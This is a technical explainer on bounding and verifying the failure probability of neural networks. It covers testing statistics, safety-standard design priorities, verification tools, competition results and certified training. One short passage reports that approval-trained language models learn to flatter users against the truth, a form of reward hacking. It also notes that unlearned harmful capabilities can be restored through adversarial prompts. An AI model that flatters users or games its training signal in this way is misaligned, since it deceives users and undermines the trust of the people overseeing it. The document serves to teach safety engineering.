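# Designing neural networks to keep their probability of failure low

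## What a bound on failure probability says

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Its architecture, which stays fixed, consists of the layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. Training adjusts the parameters, usually through many small corrections that lower the average error on a collection of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down rule by rule, so a network that performs well on average may still fail badly on an input that its developers never tried.

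Developers can look for such failures after training, for instance by formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network obeys a written rule. They can also choose the architecture and parameters so that failures are rare from the start. Either way, they need a definition of failure and a way to state how rare it is.

### Failure probability

Take, as an illustration, a network f that reads a patient's blood glucose and recent meals and returns a dose of insulin. The specification is the written rule that determines which outputs count as failures; here it could be a maximum dose for each glucose level. The operating distribution is the distribution of inputs that the network meets in use, in this case the readings of the patients who wear the device. The failure probability is then

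p(θ) = Pr[f(x) breaks the specification], for x drawn from the operating distribution.

An equivalent form assigns each input 1 if the output breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, weights these values by how often each input occurs, and adds them up. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this form for image classifiers and credits the framework to Webb and colleagues (2018). Its distribution covers random changes to a single picture, so the result is a local failure rate. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, also defines a global rate, which is the average of the local rates over all the inputs the network may receive. A low global rate can hide high local ones. For example, a global rate of one in a thousand can mean that one patient in a thousand receives a wrong dose every time.

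The input x is random, and in some systems the model's output for a given input is random too. A language model picks each word at random, using probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce 999 acceptable answers and then a failure. For such a model, p has to average over both the prompts and the model's sampling. The results of training and testing also depend on chance, because developers use finite samples of data. A different training sample would have given them different parameters, and a different test sample would have given them a different estimate of p for the same parameters.

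### Kinds of guarantee

The strictest guarantee covers every input in a stated set. For example, it might ensure that the dose stays below the maximum for all glucose readings between two limits. It holds however often each input occurs, and even if an attacker chooses the input. It doesn't cover inputs outside the set, so if 99.9% of real readings fall inside the limits, the guarantee shows only that p ≤ 0.001.

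A weaker guarantee allows failures on a small fraction of inputs. Zhao describes this as a change from asking whether any bad input exists to asking what proportion of inputs is bad. Some methods can bound that proportion without depending on a random sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the input follows a Gaussian distribution and divides the input space into boxes. It proves that some boxes are wholly safe and others wholly unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. These limits hold provided that the Gaussian describes the real inputs.

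Worst-case robustness tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and can require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problem, exempting even a tiny fraction of inputs from the guarantee reduces the data requirement to that of ordinary learning, with almost no loss of accuracy. This weaker guarantee gives little protection against someone deliberately searching for the exempted inputs.

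When developers estimate p from a sample, they can offer only a bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If they repeated the procedure with fresh data, the bound would be true at least 1 − δ of the time. Readers easily confuse the bound on p with δ, which limits how often the bound is false. Suppose a training method returns parameters with p ≤ 0.001 in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the network could fail on every input. Averaged over runs, the chance that a new input causes a failure could therefore be as high as 5.1%, about fifty times the bound.

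Several of these probabilities can appear in one statement. The method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) samples a network's outputs to estimate their range. The range holds for a stated fraction of inputs, at a stated confidence, and the method does not control violations in the remaining fraction. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes work on image classifiers that combines three figures: a probability of misclassification under random changes, a probability that this first probability stays below a tolerance, and a significance level. It argues that such figures only approximate the property people care about, and that robustness may not need to be a rate at all. This objection is reasonable for local rates, where researchers often choose the random changes for convenience. It is weaker for p(θ) as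 defined above, because engineers and insurers need to know how often a device will fail.

### From one use to a whole deployment

Even when the probability of failure per use is small, failure can become likely over many uses. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ when p is small. An insulin device that recommends a dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 recommendations a year, so ten devices make more than a million. With p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a p of about 10⁻⁸.

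Butler and Finelli (1993) applied the same formula to flight control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example requires a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A controller that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 on such a flight, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. One reason for such a strict requirement is that fleets are large. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a calculation that, at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

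The formula assumes that uses fail independently and at a constant rate, which real deployments often violate. For example, a language model with p = 0.001 might fail on each prompt once in a thousand attempts, so a user who submits one prompt a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. The same average p could also mean that one prompt in a thousand always fails and the rest never do. Repeating a prompt then makes no difference, and 99.9% of users who repeat a single prompt will never see a failure. Even without independence, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is at most N times p.

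### What failure-free tests can support

Suppose developers draw n test inputs independently from the operating distribution and the network passes every test. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. When p is 3/n or more, that chance is below e⁻³, which is just under 5%. If developers conclude that p is below 3/n whenever a network passes all n tests, they will therefore be misled in less than 5% of such sets of tests, whatever the true p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is standard in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant has shown.

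With confidence 1 − δ, the bound after n tests without a failure is ln(1/δ)/n. Because of the logarithm, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% for the same bound takes less than five times as many tests. Lowering the bound by a factor of a thousand at the same confidence takes a thousand times as many. Exact bounds from held-out tests extend the reasoning to runs with some failures.

| Target for p | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Time at one millisecond per test | Chance of at least one failure in a million independent uses |
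|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 seconds | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 50 minutes | 63% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 35 days | 0.1% |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 34,000 years | 3 in a billion |

Butler and Finelli concluded from similar arithmetic that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability, as did Littlewood and Strigini. For the ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that a single test unit would on average run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

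Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who begins in ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore 50%, and a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. An observer who can test for only 10³ hours and wants to finish with a median of 10⁶ hours must essentially have believed in that median before testing.

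Finding and repairing failures during testing brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so strictly, the count of clean tests restarts at zero after each repair. This risk seems worse for neural networks, since retraining can change the output on inputs that the network used to handle correctly.

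Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument about avionics applies only partly to a network that a computer can run thousands of times a second. They made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their flight target needs only 1.3 years of testing. The insulin network is closer to this case than to a flight controller, and 35 days of computing for a bound of 10⁻⁹ per use is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulations that need few resources had made test length less of a problem. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

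They still worried about whether the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, deserve the same trust as the result. For a maximum dose, the oracle compares two numbers. For a rule such as "gives no dangerous medical advice", the oracle is a human or another model, and if it never recognises some type of failure, the tests will record none of those failures, however common they are. The three billion inputs must also come from the operating distribution, and a simulator supplies only the situations that its programmers included. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

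### Why safety standards put design first

If tests can support only part of a claim, the rest must come from reasons to expect few failures before testing begins. A developer's good record with a method is a weak reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who knows nothing beforehand and sees ten successes in ten projects should still give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of missing its target. A stronger reason is a property of the product itself, such as an output layer that cannot produce a dose above the maximum. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini urged engineers to favour designs that make it easier to collect evidence by testing and by proof.

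Safety engineering outside computing had come to prefer design for a more practical reason. The main statement of this preference is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for the drafters of all other safety standards. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk. It ranks the ways to reduce risk. Inherently safe design comes first, meaning changes to the product's design or operating characteristics that remove hazards or reduce risks. Guards and protective devices come second, for risks that design cannot reasonably remove. Information for users comes last and may not substitute for the other two. The guide bases this order on experience that measures built into a product are likely to stay effective, whereas guards fail or people bypass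 them, and users ignore instructions.

For the insulin network, inherently safe design would be an architecture or set of parameters that keeps the dose within limits. A separate program that blocks excessive doses is a guard, and a warning in the manual is information. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply this order to the most capable general-purpose models. They put measures on training data first, then those on the model, the surrounding system and society at large. They note that removing dangerous material from the training data resembles inherently safe design, but that its rank depends on whether it reduces risk reliably, which so far varies by capability.

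Guide 51's reasoning fits some neural network designs better than others. A limit enforced by the architecture holds for every value of θ, so further training cannot remove it. Safe behaviour that exists only in the parameters is less durable. Ziosi and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose a harmful capability, suppress it in most situations, but users can bring it back with adversarial prompts or additional training. Unlearning changes the product itself, yet it can still fail in the way Guide 51 describes for guards.

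### Breaking the rule and missing the aim

A small p means that the network rarely violates its specification, but the specification may poorly capture what its designers wanted. If it only sets a maximum insulin dose, a network that always returns a dose of zero has a failure probability of exactly 0 for every input, yet it would leave a diabetic patient untreated. Adding a minimum dose to the specification would fix this example, but only if someone notices that the requirement is missing.

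Training can create the same gap without anyone noticing. Ziosi and colleagues describe language models that learn from human approval and come to flatter users at the expense of the truth. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on an imperfect training signal in ways its designers did not want. If the specification defined success as approval, these flattering answers would count as successes.

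A proof does not guarantee safety either because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They suggest assigning a probability to the assumption that the description matches and, to be cautious, counting every mismatch as a system failure. The chance of harm is then at most p plus the chance that the specification has left out something that matters. If engineers put that second chance at 1%, reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ leaves the bound at about 1%.

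## Checking a network after it has been trained

Even with a good specification, developers face two different problems. Verification starts from a finished network, so θ is fixed. In its strict form, the task is to decide whether

f(x) meets the specification for every x in X,

where X is a stated set of inputs. In its probabilistic form, the task is to decide whether p(θ) ≤ ε for a stated limit ε. Design starts without a network. Developers search over architectures and values of θ for a network that does its job well and also meets the specification or the limit.

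*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) expresses the difference between checking a network and designing one by putting "there exists a θ such that" in front of "for every x", where θ is the network's parameters and x is its input. A network that always returns an insulin dose of zero would satisfy that formula, so a design problem also needs a performance requirement.

Designing a network is harder than verifying one. One bad input disproves a claim about a fixed network, and running the network once confirms that the input is bad. Checking a proposed set of parameters θ, however, requires solving a verification problem. Cohen and Stricman therefore put design in a higher class of computational difficulty (Σ₂-complete) than verification (NP-complete). Developers seldom try to solve the design problem exactly. Instead, they train a network, check it, and try again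 if it fails.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the output y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The specification requires y ≥ 0.5. Neither x nor x + 1 is negative in this range, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x, and the network meets the specification by a margin of 0.5.

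One way to try to prove this is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies in [0, 1], then ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1]. Their difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so the method returns [0, 2] as the range of y. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y ≥ 0.5, because the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x. For y to be 0, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) would both have to equal 1, but the first equals 1 only at x = 0 and the second only at x = 1.

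A bound like this is loose, but it is sound because the true value never lies outside it. A sound method never certifies an unsafe network as safe. A complete method also proves every true property, given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, so a network may still be safe even if the method fails to prove it.

Cutting the input range in half tightens the bounds on y. For x in [0, 0.5], the neurons lie in [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same range, so y ≥ 0.5 for every input. With k equal pieces, the method proves y ≥ 1 − 1/k. Proving a specification of y ≥ 0.99 would take 100 pieces, and no finite number would prove y ≥ 1, although it is true. The work also grows steeply with the number of inputs, since cutting each of ten inputs into 100 pieces produces 10²⁰ boxes.

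Linear relaxation avoids much of this work by carrying formulas in x through the network. On [0, 1] it finds y = (x + 1) − x = 1 immediately. It has to approximate only when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. For example, if x can range from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(x) has a kink at 0, so the method encloses the graph between two straight lines. The upper line, (x + 1)/2, joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1.

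Subtracting the upper line from x + 1 shows that y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. Subtracting the lower line with slope 1 shows that y ≤ 1. The result, [0, 1], is the exact range of y, whereas intervals would give [−1, 2]. But with a slope of 0, the upper limit would be 2, so some verifiers adjust these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines accumulate from layer to layer, and even the best slopes may leave a true property unproved. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases, which in the example would be x < 0 and x ≥ 0. When x < 0, ReLU(x) = 0 and y = x + 1. When x ≥ 0, y = 1. Neither case needs an approximation. The algorithm computes bounds for each case, sets aside the cases it has settled, and divides the rest by the sign of another neuron's input. The procedure is complete because a ReLU network has finitely many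 neurons, so it eventually finishes, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

### Why a complete check can take so long

According to Cohen and Stricman, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast solution.

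*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems built from logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. The benchmark encodes the puzzle as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Half of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. An input that breaks the specification exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

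NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual problems are easier. Four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Thirteen took part in 2026, on rented computers of equal cost and with a time limit for each question. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranked it first among seven tools the year before. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant,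 answered 3,108.

The table gives the winner's results on six of the benchmarks. "Unsolved" includes timeouts, errors and answers of "unknown".

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
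| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools for checking trained networks have become much faster, as results on ACAS Xu show. Its 45 networks advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and they replace a lookup table about a thousand times their size. The first attempts to check whether the networks satisfied given properties took from seconds to days per case, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the property held in 139 and finding a violation in the other 47. Branching accounts for much of this success. A deliberately simple tool that used linear relaxation without branching proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

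The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved every question about VGG16 but left 77 of 200 unresolved for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. This is partly because some VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while every transformer question allows all pixels to change slightly. The benchmark also excludes transformer questions that a basic linear relaxation could easily resolve.

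Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and a verifier has to approximate each of them. To make verification feasible, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The competition includes language tasks only on a small scale. In safeNLP, a separate language model turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers, and a small network classifies that point, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark uses many rewordings of each sentence and the smallest box that contains the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produces the points, and a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box.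 A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces.

### How far to trust a proof

Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner's only error was on a benchmark designed with hidden counterexamples to expose unsound tools. On ordinary benchmarks, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so they may have missed other errors.

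On the transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than the winner. But the benchmark excluded questions for which a standard attack had found a counterexample, which left few that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Its score on the transformers is therefore weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

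Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a real computer rounds the result of each operation. If an output lies very close to a limit, rounding may make the network break a rule that it would obey in exact arithmetic. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, developers who treat a proof as showing that p is zero on X should allow for the chance that the verifier is wrong.

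How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the parameters represent the network's function. Relusplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites networks so that more neurons can receive both positive and negative inputs, without changing any output. This makes a property harder to prove but doesn't affect whether it is true. Developers therefore have a reason to choose parameters that make the later proof easier, though this isn't always enough. The organisers describe six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided, including 14% of those for one network.

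### Putting bounds on the failure probability

When a network violates a rule for some inputs, developers may still want to know how often. Probabilistic verification gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure, p, for a stated input distribution.

In the small network, suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the specification requires y > 0.5. For negative x, y = x + 1, so the network fails when x ≤ −0.5, and p is exactly 0.25. A verifier that uses only the linear bounds (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ x + 1 can still bound p. The lower bound exceeds 0.5 whenever x > 0, so at least half of the inputs are safe. The upper bound is at most 0.5 whenever x ≤ −0.5, so at least a quarter fail, and p is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0 makes the bounds exact and gives p = 0.25.

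*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends this procedure to larger networks. The program keeps a list of cases, each of which fixes the signs of some neurons' inputs. For each case, it uses linear bounds to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that the input belongs to the case and the output is safe. Adding up these limits over all cases gives bounds on the probability that the network's output is safe. If these bounds don't settle whether the network meets its target, the program splits the case with the widest gap between its limits. Wang and Tsiotras prove that, for ReLU networks, the procedure ends with the right answer after finitely many splits.

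BaB-prob, a method that splits neurons, was tested on whether it could determine if a network would keep its correct answer at least 95% of the time when random Gaussian noise was added to its inputs. Each question had a limit of 120 seconds. For a classifier of handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob reached a decision every time, while two earlier methods each did so 23% of the time. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, its rate fell to 57%, against 7% for each of the others. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, BaB-prob decided 48% of the questions, while a method that splits the input range decided 92%. Splitting neurons seems to help mainly when a network has many inputs.

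The target in these tests was modest, allowing p to be as high as 5%. Wang and Tsiotras also estimated the probability of each case by sampling, because exact calculation was slow. Their confidence in the final answers nearly always exceeded 99.99%. The formula for failure-free tests gives the same confidence that p ≤ 5% after 185 clean runs of the network. A network that sometimes fails would need more runs, but the comparison suggests that sampling removes much of the method's advantage over ordinary testing.

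The method of Li and colleagues divides the inputs into boxes and tries to prove each box wholly safe or wholly unsafe. A simple formula gives the exact probability of each box, and sampling is used only to decide where to cut. The program samples inputs, favouring those whose outputs lie near the border between safe and unsafe, and fits a decision tree that places the cuts along that border. It then checks each box by linear relaxation and returns to the undecided box with the highest probability.

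On nine ACAS Xu networks, this left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the total probability undecided after at most six and a half minutes. An earlier tool, ProbStar, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided, and basic branch and bound had not finished after two hours. For one network, the bounds on p were 2.8% and 7.7%, which proves that the network breaks the rule more than once in 40 uses under the assumed distribution. For another, the bounds were 0 and 1.5%.

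These bounds are far too wide to establish a p of 10⁻⁶. Narrowing them requires smaller and smaller boxes along the border, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share was between 8% and 65%.

A bad output also doesn't always cause an accident, and a series of individually reasonable outputs can end in one. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore bound the chance that two aircraft come dangerously close at any point in an encounter. They divide the controller's input space into cells and use a verifier to list all the advice the network could give in each cell. They then work backwards from the dangerous cells, which are assigned a probability of 1. For every earlier cell, they assume that the network gives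 the worst advice on the list and that each possible movement of the aircraft leads to the worst cell it could reach.

The result is an upper bound on the chance of a near collision, provided the model of the aircraft's motion is right. That model includes some human error. For most kinds of advice, for example, it assumes the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Using small cells only where the advice changes reduced the verification time from an estimated four and a half hours to 11 minutes. But each of these networks has only four inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale well to controllers that work from images.

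### What follows a failed check

If a verifier runs out of time, developers don't know whether the network is unsafe or just hard to check. They can allow more time, shrink X or train a different network. Developers learn more from a counterexample, because it is a specific input on which they can see the network fail.

When a check finds inputs on which the network fails, developers usually add them to the training data and train again. The new network may still fail on neighbouring inputs, and retraining can introduce new faults, so developers have to repeat the whole check. This cycle may never produce a proof. If it does, the earlier failures do not weaken the proof, whereas repeatedly testing new candidates on the same data weakens a statistical guarantee.

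Cohen and Stricman try to avoid the cycle by repairing the network directly. They keep most of its parameters fixed and use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, to choose new values for the few others. The new values must make the specification hold for every x in a region. If the solver finds such values, the repaired network is proven to meet the specification throughout that region.

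One of Cohen and Stricman's examples was a network with eight neurons, trained on four points, that sorted points on a plane into two classes. They wanted it to give the correct class everywhere within a set distance of one of the four points. The solver achieved this by changing one weight and one bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its input), but the network's decisions elsewhere changed considerably. When they also required the correct class at all four points, the repair preserved more of the original behaviour. This added condition served as the performance requirement that a design problem needs.

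The method has worked only on tiny networks. The main experiments used networks with 22 and 162 parameters, compared with 13,000 for ACAS Xu. The solver's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so the method can change only a few parameters at a time. Cohen and Stricman cite other researchers who adjust only the biases, or who leave the network unchanged and add a final layer that corrects forbidden outputs.

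Retraining and repair both begin after a network has failed, but verification can also help earlier. A sound bound that varies smoothly enough with θ can be part of the training loss, so that training improves the provable worst case along with average performance. And if the architecture enforces a rule, one proof covers every value of θ and doesn't have to be repeated after training.

| | Verification | Design |
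|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | Architecture, θ and specification | Task and specification |
| Searched | Inputs, for one that breaks the specification, or regions, to bound p | Architectures and values of θ |
| Returned | A proof, a counterexample, bounds on p or no answer | A network, ideally with a proof or a bound on p |
| On failure | Repair or retrain the network, then check it again | Search further, change the architecture or accept a weaker guarantee |

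## Training a network so that its safety can be proved

An image classifier gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest. Suppose the specification requires the correct class y for an image x, and still requires it after someone changes each pixel value by up to ε. Training for this rule is a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x′), y),

where the maximum covers every x′ within ε of x, and the average covers the training images. L is the loss, which grows as the correct class's score falls behind the others. Finding the minimum is the ordinary work of training. Finding the maximum is as hard as verification, and training would have to repeat it for every image each time θ changes.

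Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021) made an exact calculation of this kind part of training in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons and about 50 parameters to approximate a function while keeping its outputs out of a forbidden square. At every step they computed the exact set of outputs the network could produce, which can have up to 1,024 pieces with ten ReLUs. The trained network avoided the square, but training took five hours instead of half a second, and the average error was about three times as high. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the function itself passes through the square.

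For networks of a useful size, developers have to replace the maximum with an estimate, which can be too low or too high.

### Estimating the worst loss from below and from above

Adversarial training searches for a bad input and uses the loss there. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random permitted change and repeatedly moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any pixel that has moved further than ε. Certified training calculates a sound upper bound instead. If L_adv is the loss at the input the search found and L_ver is the bound, then

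L_adv ≤ worst loss ≤ L_ver.

A low L_ver guarantees that the worst loss is low, but a low L_adv does not, because the search may have missed the worst input. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. Ten PGD searches of 200 steps each found no permitted change that made a small network misread it, but an exhaustive search found a change that made the network read it as a 2.

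Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but leaves them hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to ε = 2/255, or two steps on its 255-step scale. The network classified 88.2% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.3% when a strong set of attacks was applied. With up to ten minutes per image, a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500, though many of the others may also be safe.

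To calculate L_ver, a program finds a lower limit mᵢ on the margin by which the correct class outscores each wrong class i. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins and falls as any of them grows, so replacing the true margins with their lower limits gives an upper bound on the loss, L_ver = L(−m, y). If every mᵢ is positive, no permitted change can alter the answer.

### The same function with different parameters

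How close L_ver comes to the worst loss depends on θ. The small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) returns 1 for every x from 0 to 1, but intervals could only show that y lies in [0, 2]. Now let training adjust the output weights and add a bias:

y = t·ReLU(x + 1) − t·ReLU(x) + (1 − t).

Setting t = 1 gives the original network, and setting t = 0 removes the two neurons' effect, leaving a constant output of 1 from the bias. The output on this range is t + (1 − t) = 1, so the function there is the same for every t. The bounds from interval arithmetic, however, are [1 − t, 1 + t]. They prove the specification y ≥ 0.5 when t is 0.5 or less, and they are exact at t = 0.

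A loss based only on the network's outputs is the same for every t, so ordinary training does not favor a lower t. Suppose the loss also includes the amount by which the proved lower limit falls short of 0.5, which is 0.5 − (1 − t) = t − 0.5. Lowering t then lowers the loss. If training starts at t = 1 and lowers t by 0.1 at each step, it reaches a provable network in five steps without changing the output for any input between 0 and 1. Outputs for inputs outside that range do change. For example, at x = −0.5, the original network returns 0.5 and the constant one returns 1.

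The aim of certified training is to find settings like these in networks with millions of parameters. A useful classifier can't be constant, so its intervals always have some width, and training the network to narrow them tends to reduce its accuracy.

### One step of interval-based training

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP), as Gowal and colleagues carried it out, repeats five operations:

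1. Run a batch of images through the network as usual and compute the clean loss, L_clean.
2. Replace each pixel value with the range from x − ε to x + ε, stored as a centre μ and a half-width r.
3. At each linear layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centre Wμ + b and the new half-width |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. At each ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the range.
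4. At the output, subtract the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct one. This gives the margins m and hence L_ver.
5. Compute L = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver, and move θ slightly in the direction that lowers L.

The term |W|r explains why intervals become loose. Two weights of opposite sign may cancel in the ordinary calculation, as they do in the small network, but their sizes add in the half-width. Training on L_ver therefore discourages large weights that cancel each other.

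At the start of training, the bounds are so loose that using L_ver alone often makes training diverge. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raised ε to its target and lowered κ to ½. The gradual increase in ε, called the ramp-up, was necessary. Networks also generalised better when trained with a larger ε than the one used in the final check.

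Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. For a small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An earlier method that used linear relaxation took two minutes.

After training, the intervals gave nearly as tight a bound as a compute-intensive exact solver. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), intervals alone showed that at most 8.21% of test images could be misclassified, and the solver lowered this only to 8.05%. The networks had adapted to one method of proof, which can make them harder to prove safe by another. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a smaller network with intervals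 at the same ε. Intervals left 10.7% of images uncertified, while CROWN, a linear relaxation that normally gives tighter bounds, left 65.3%.

Interval training greatly reduced accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with reduced images and 1,000 classes, a network trained this way with an ε of just 1/255 misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for an ordinarily trained network.

### Tighter bounds, smaller boxes and added attacks

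Later methods try to recover some of that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept the cheap intervals for the inner layers and used linear relaxation only to bound the final margins, working backwards from the output. In CROWN-IBP, as they called it, the verified part of the loss is

L(−[(1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP], y).

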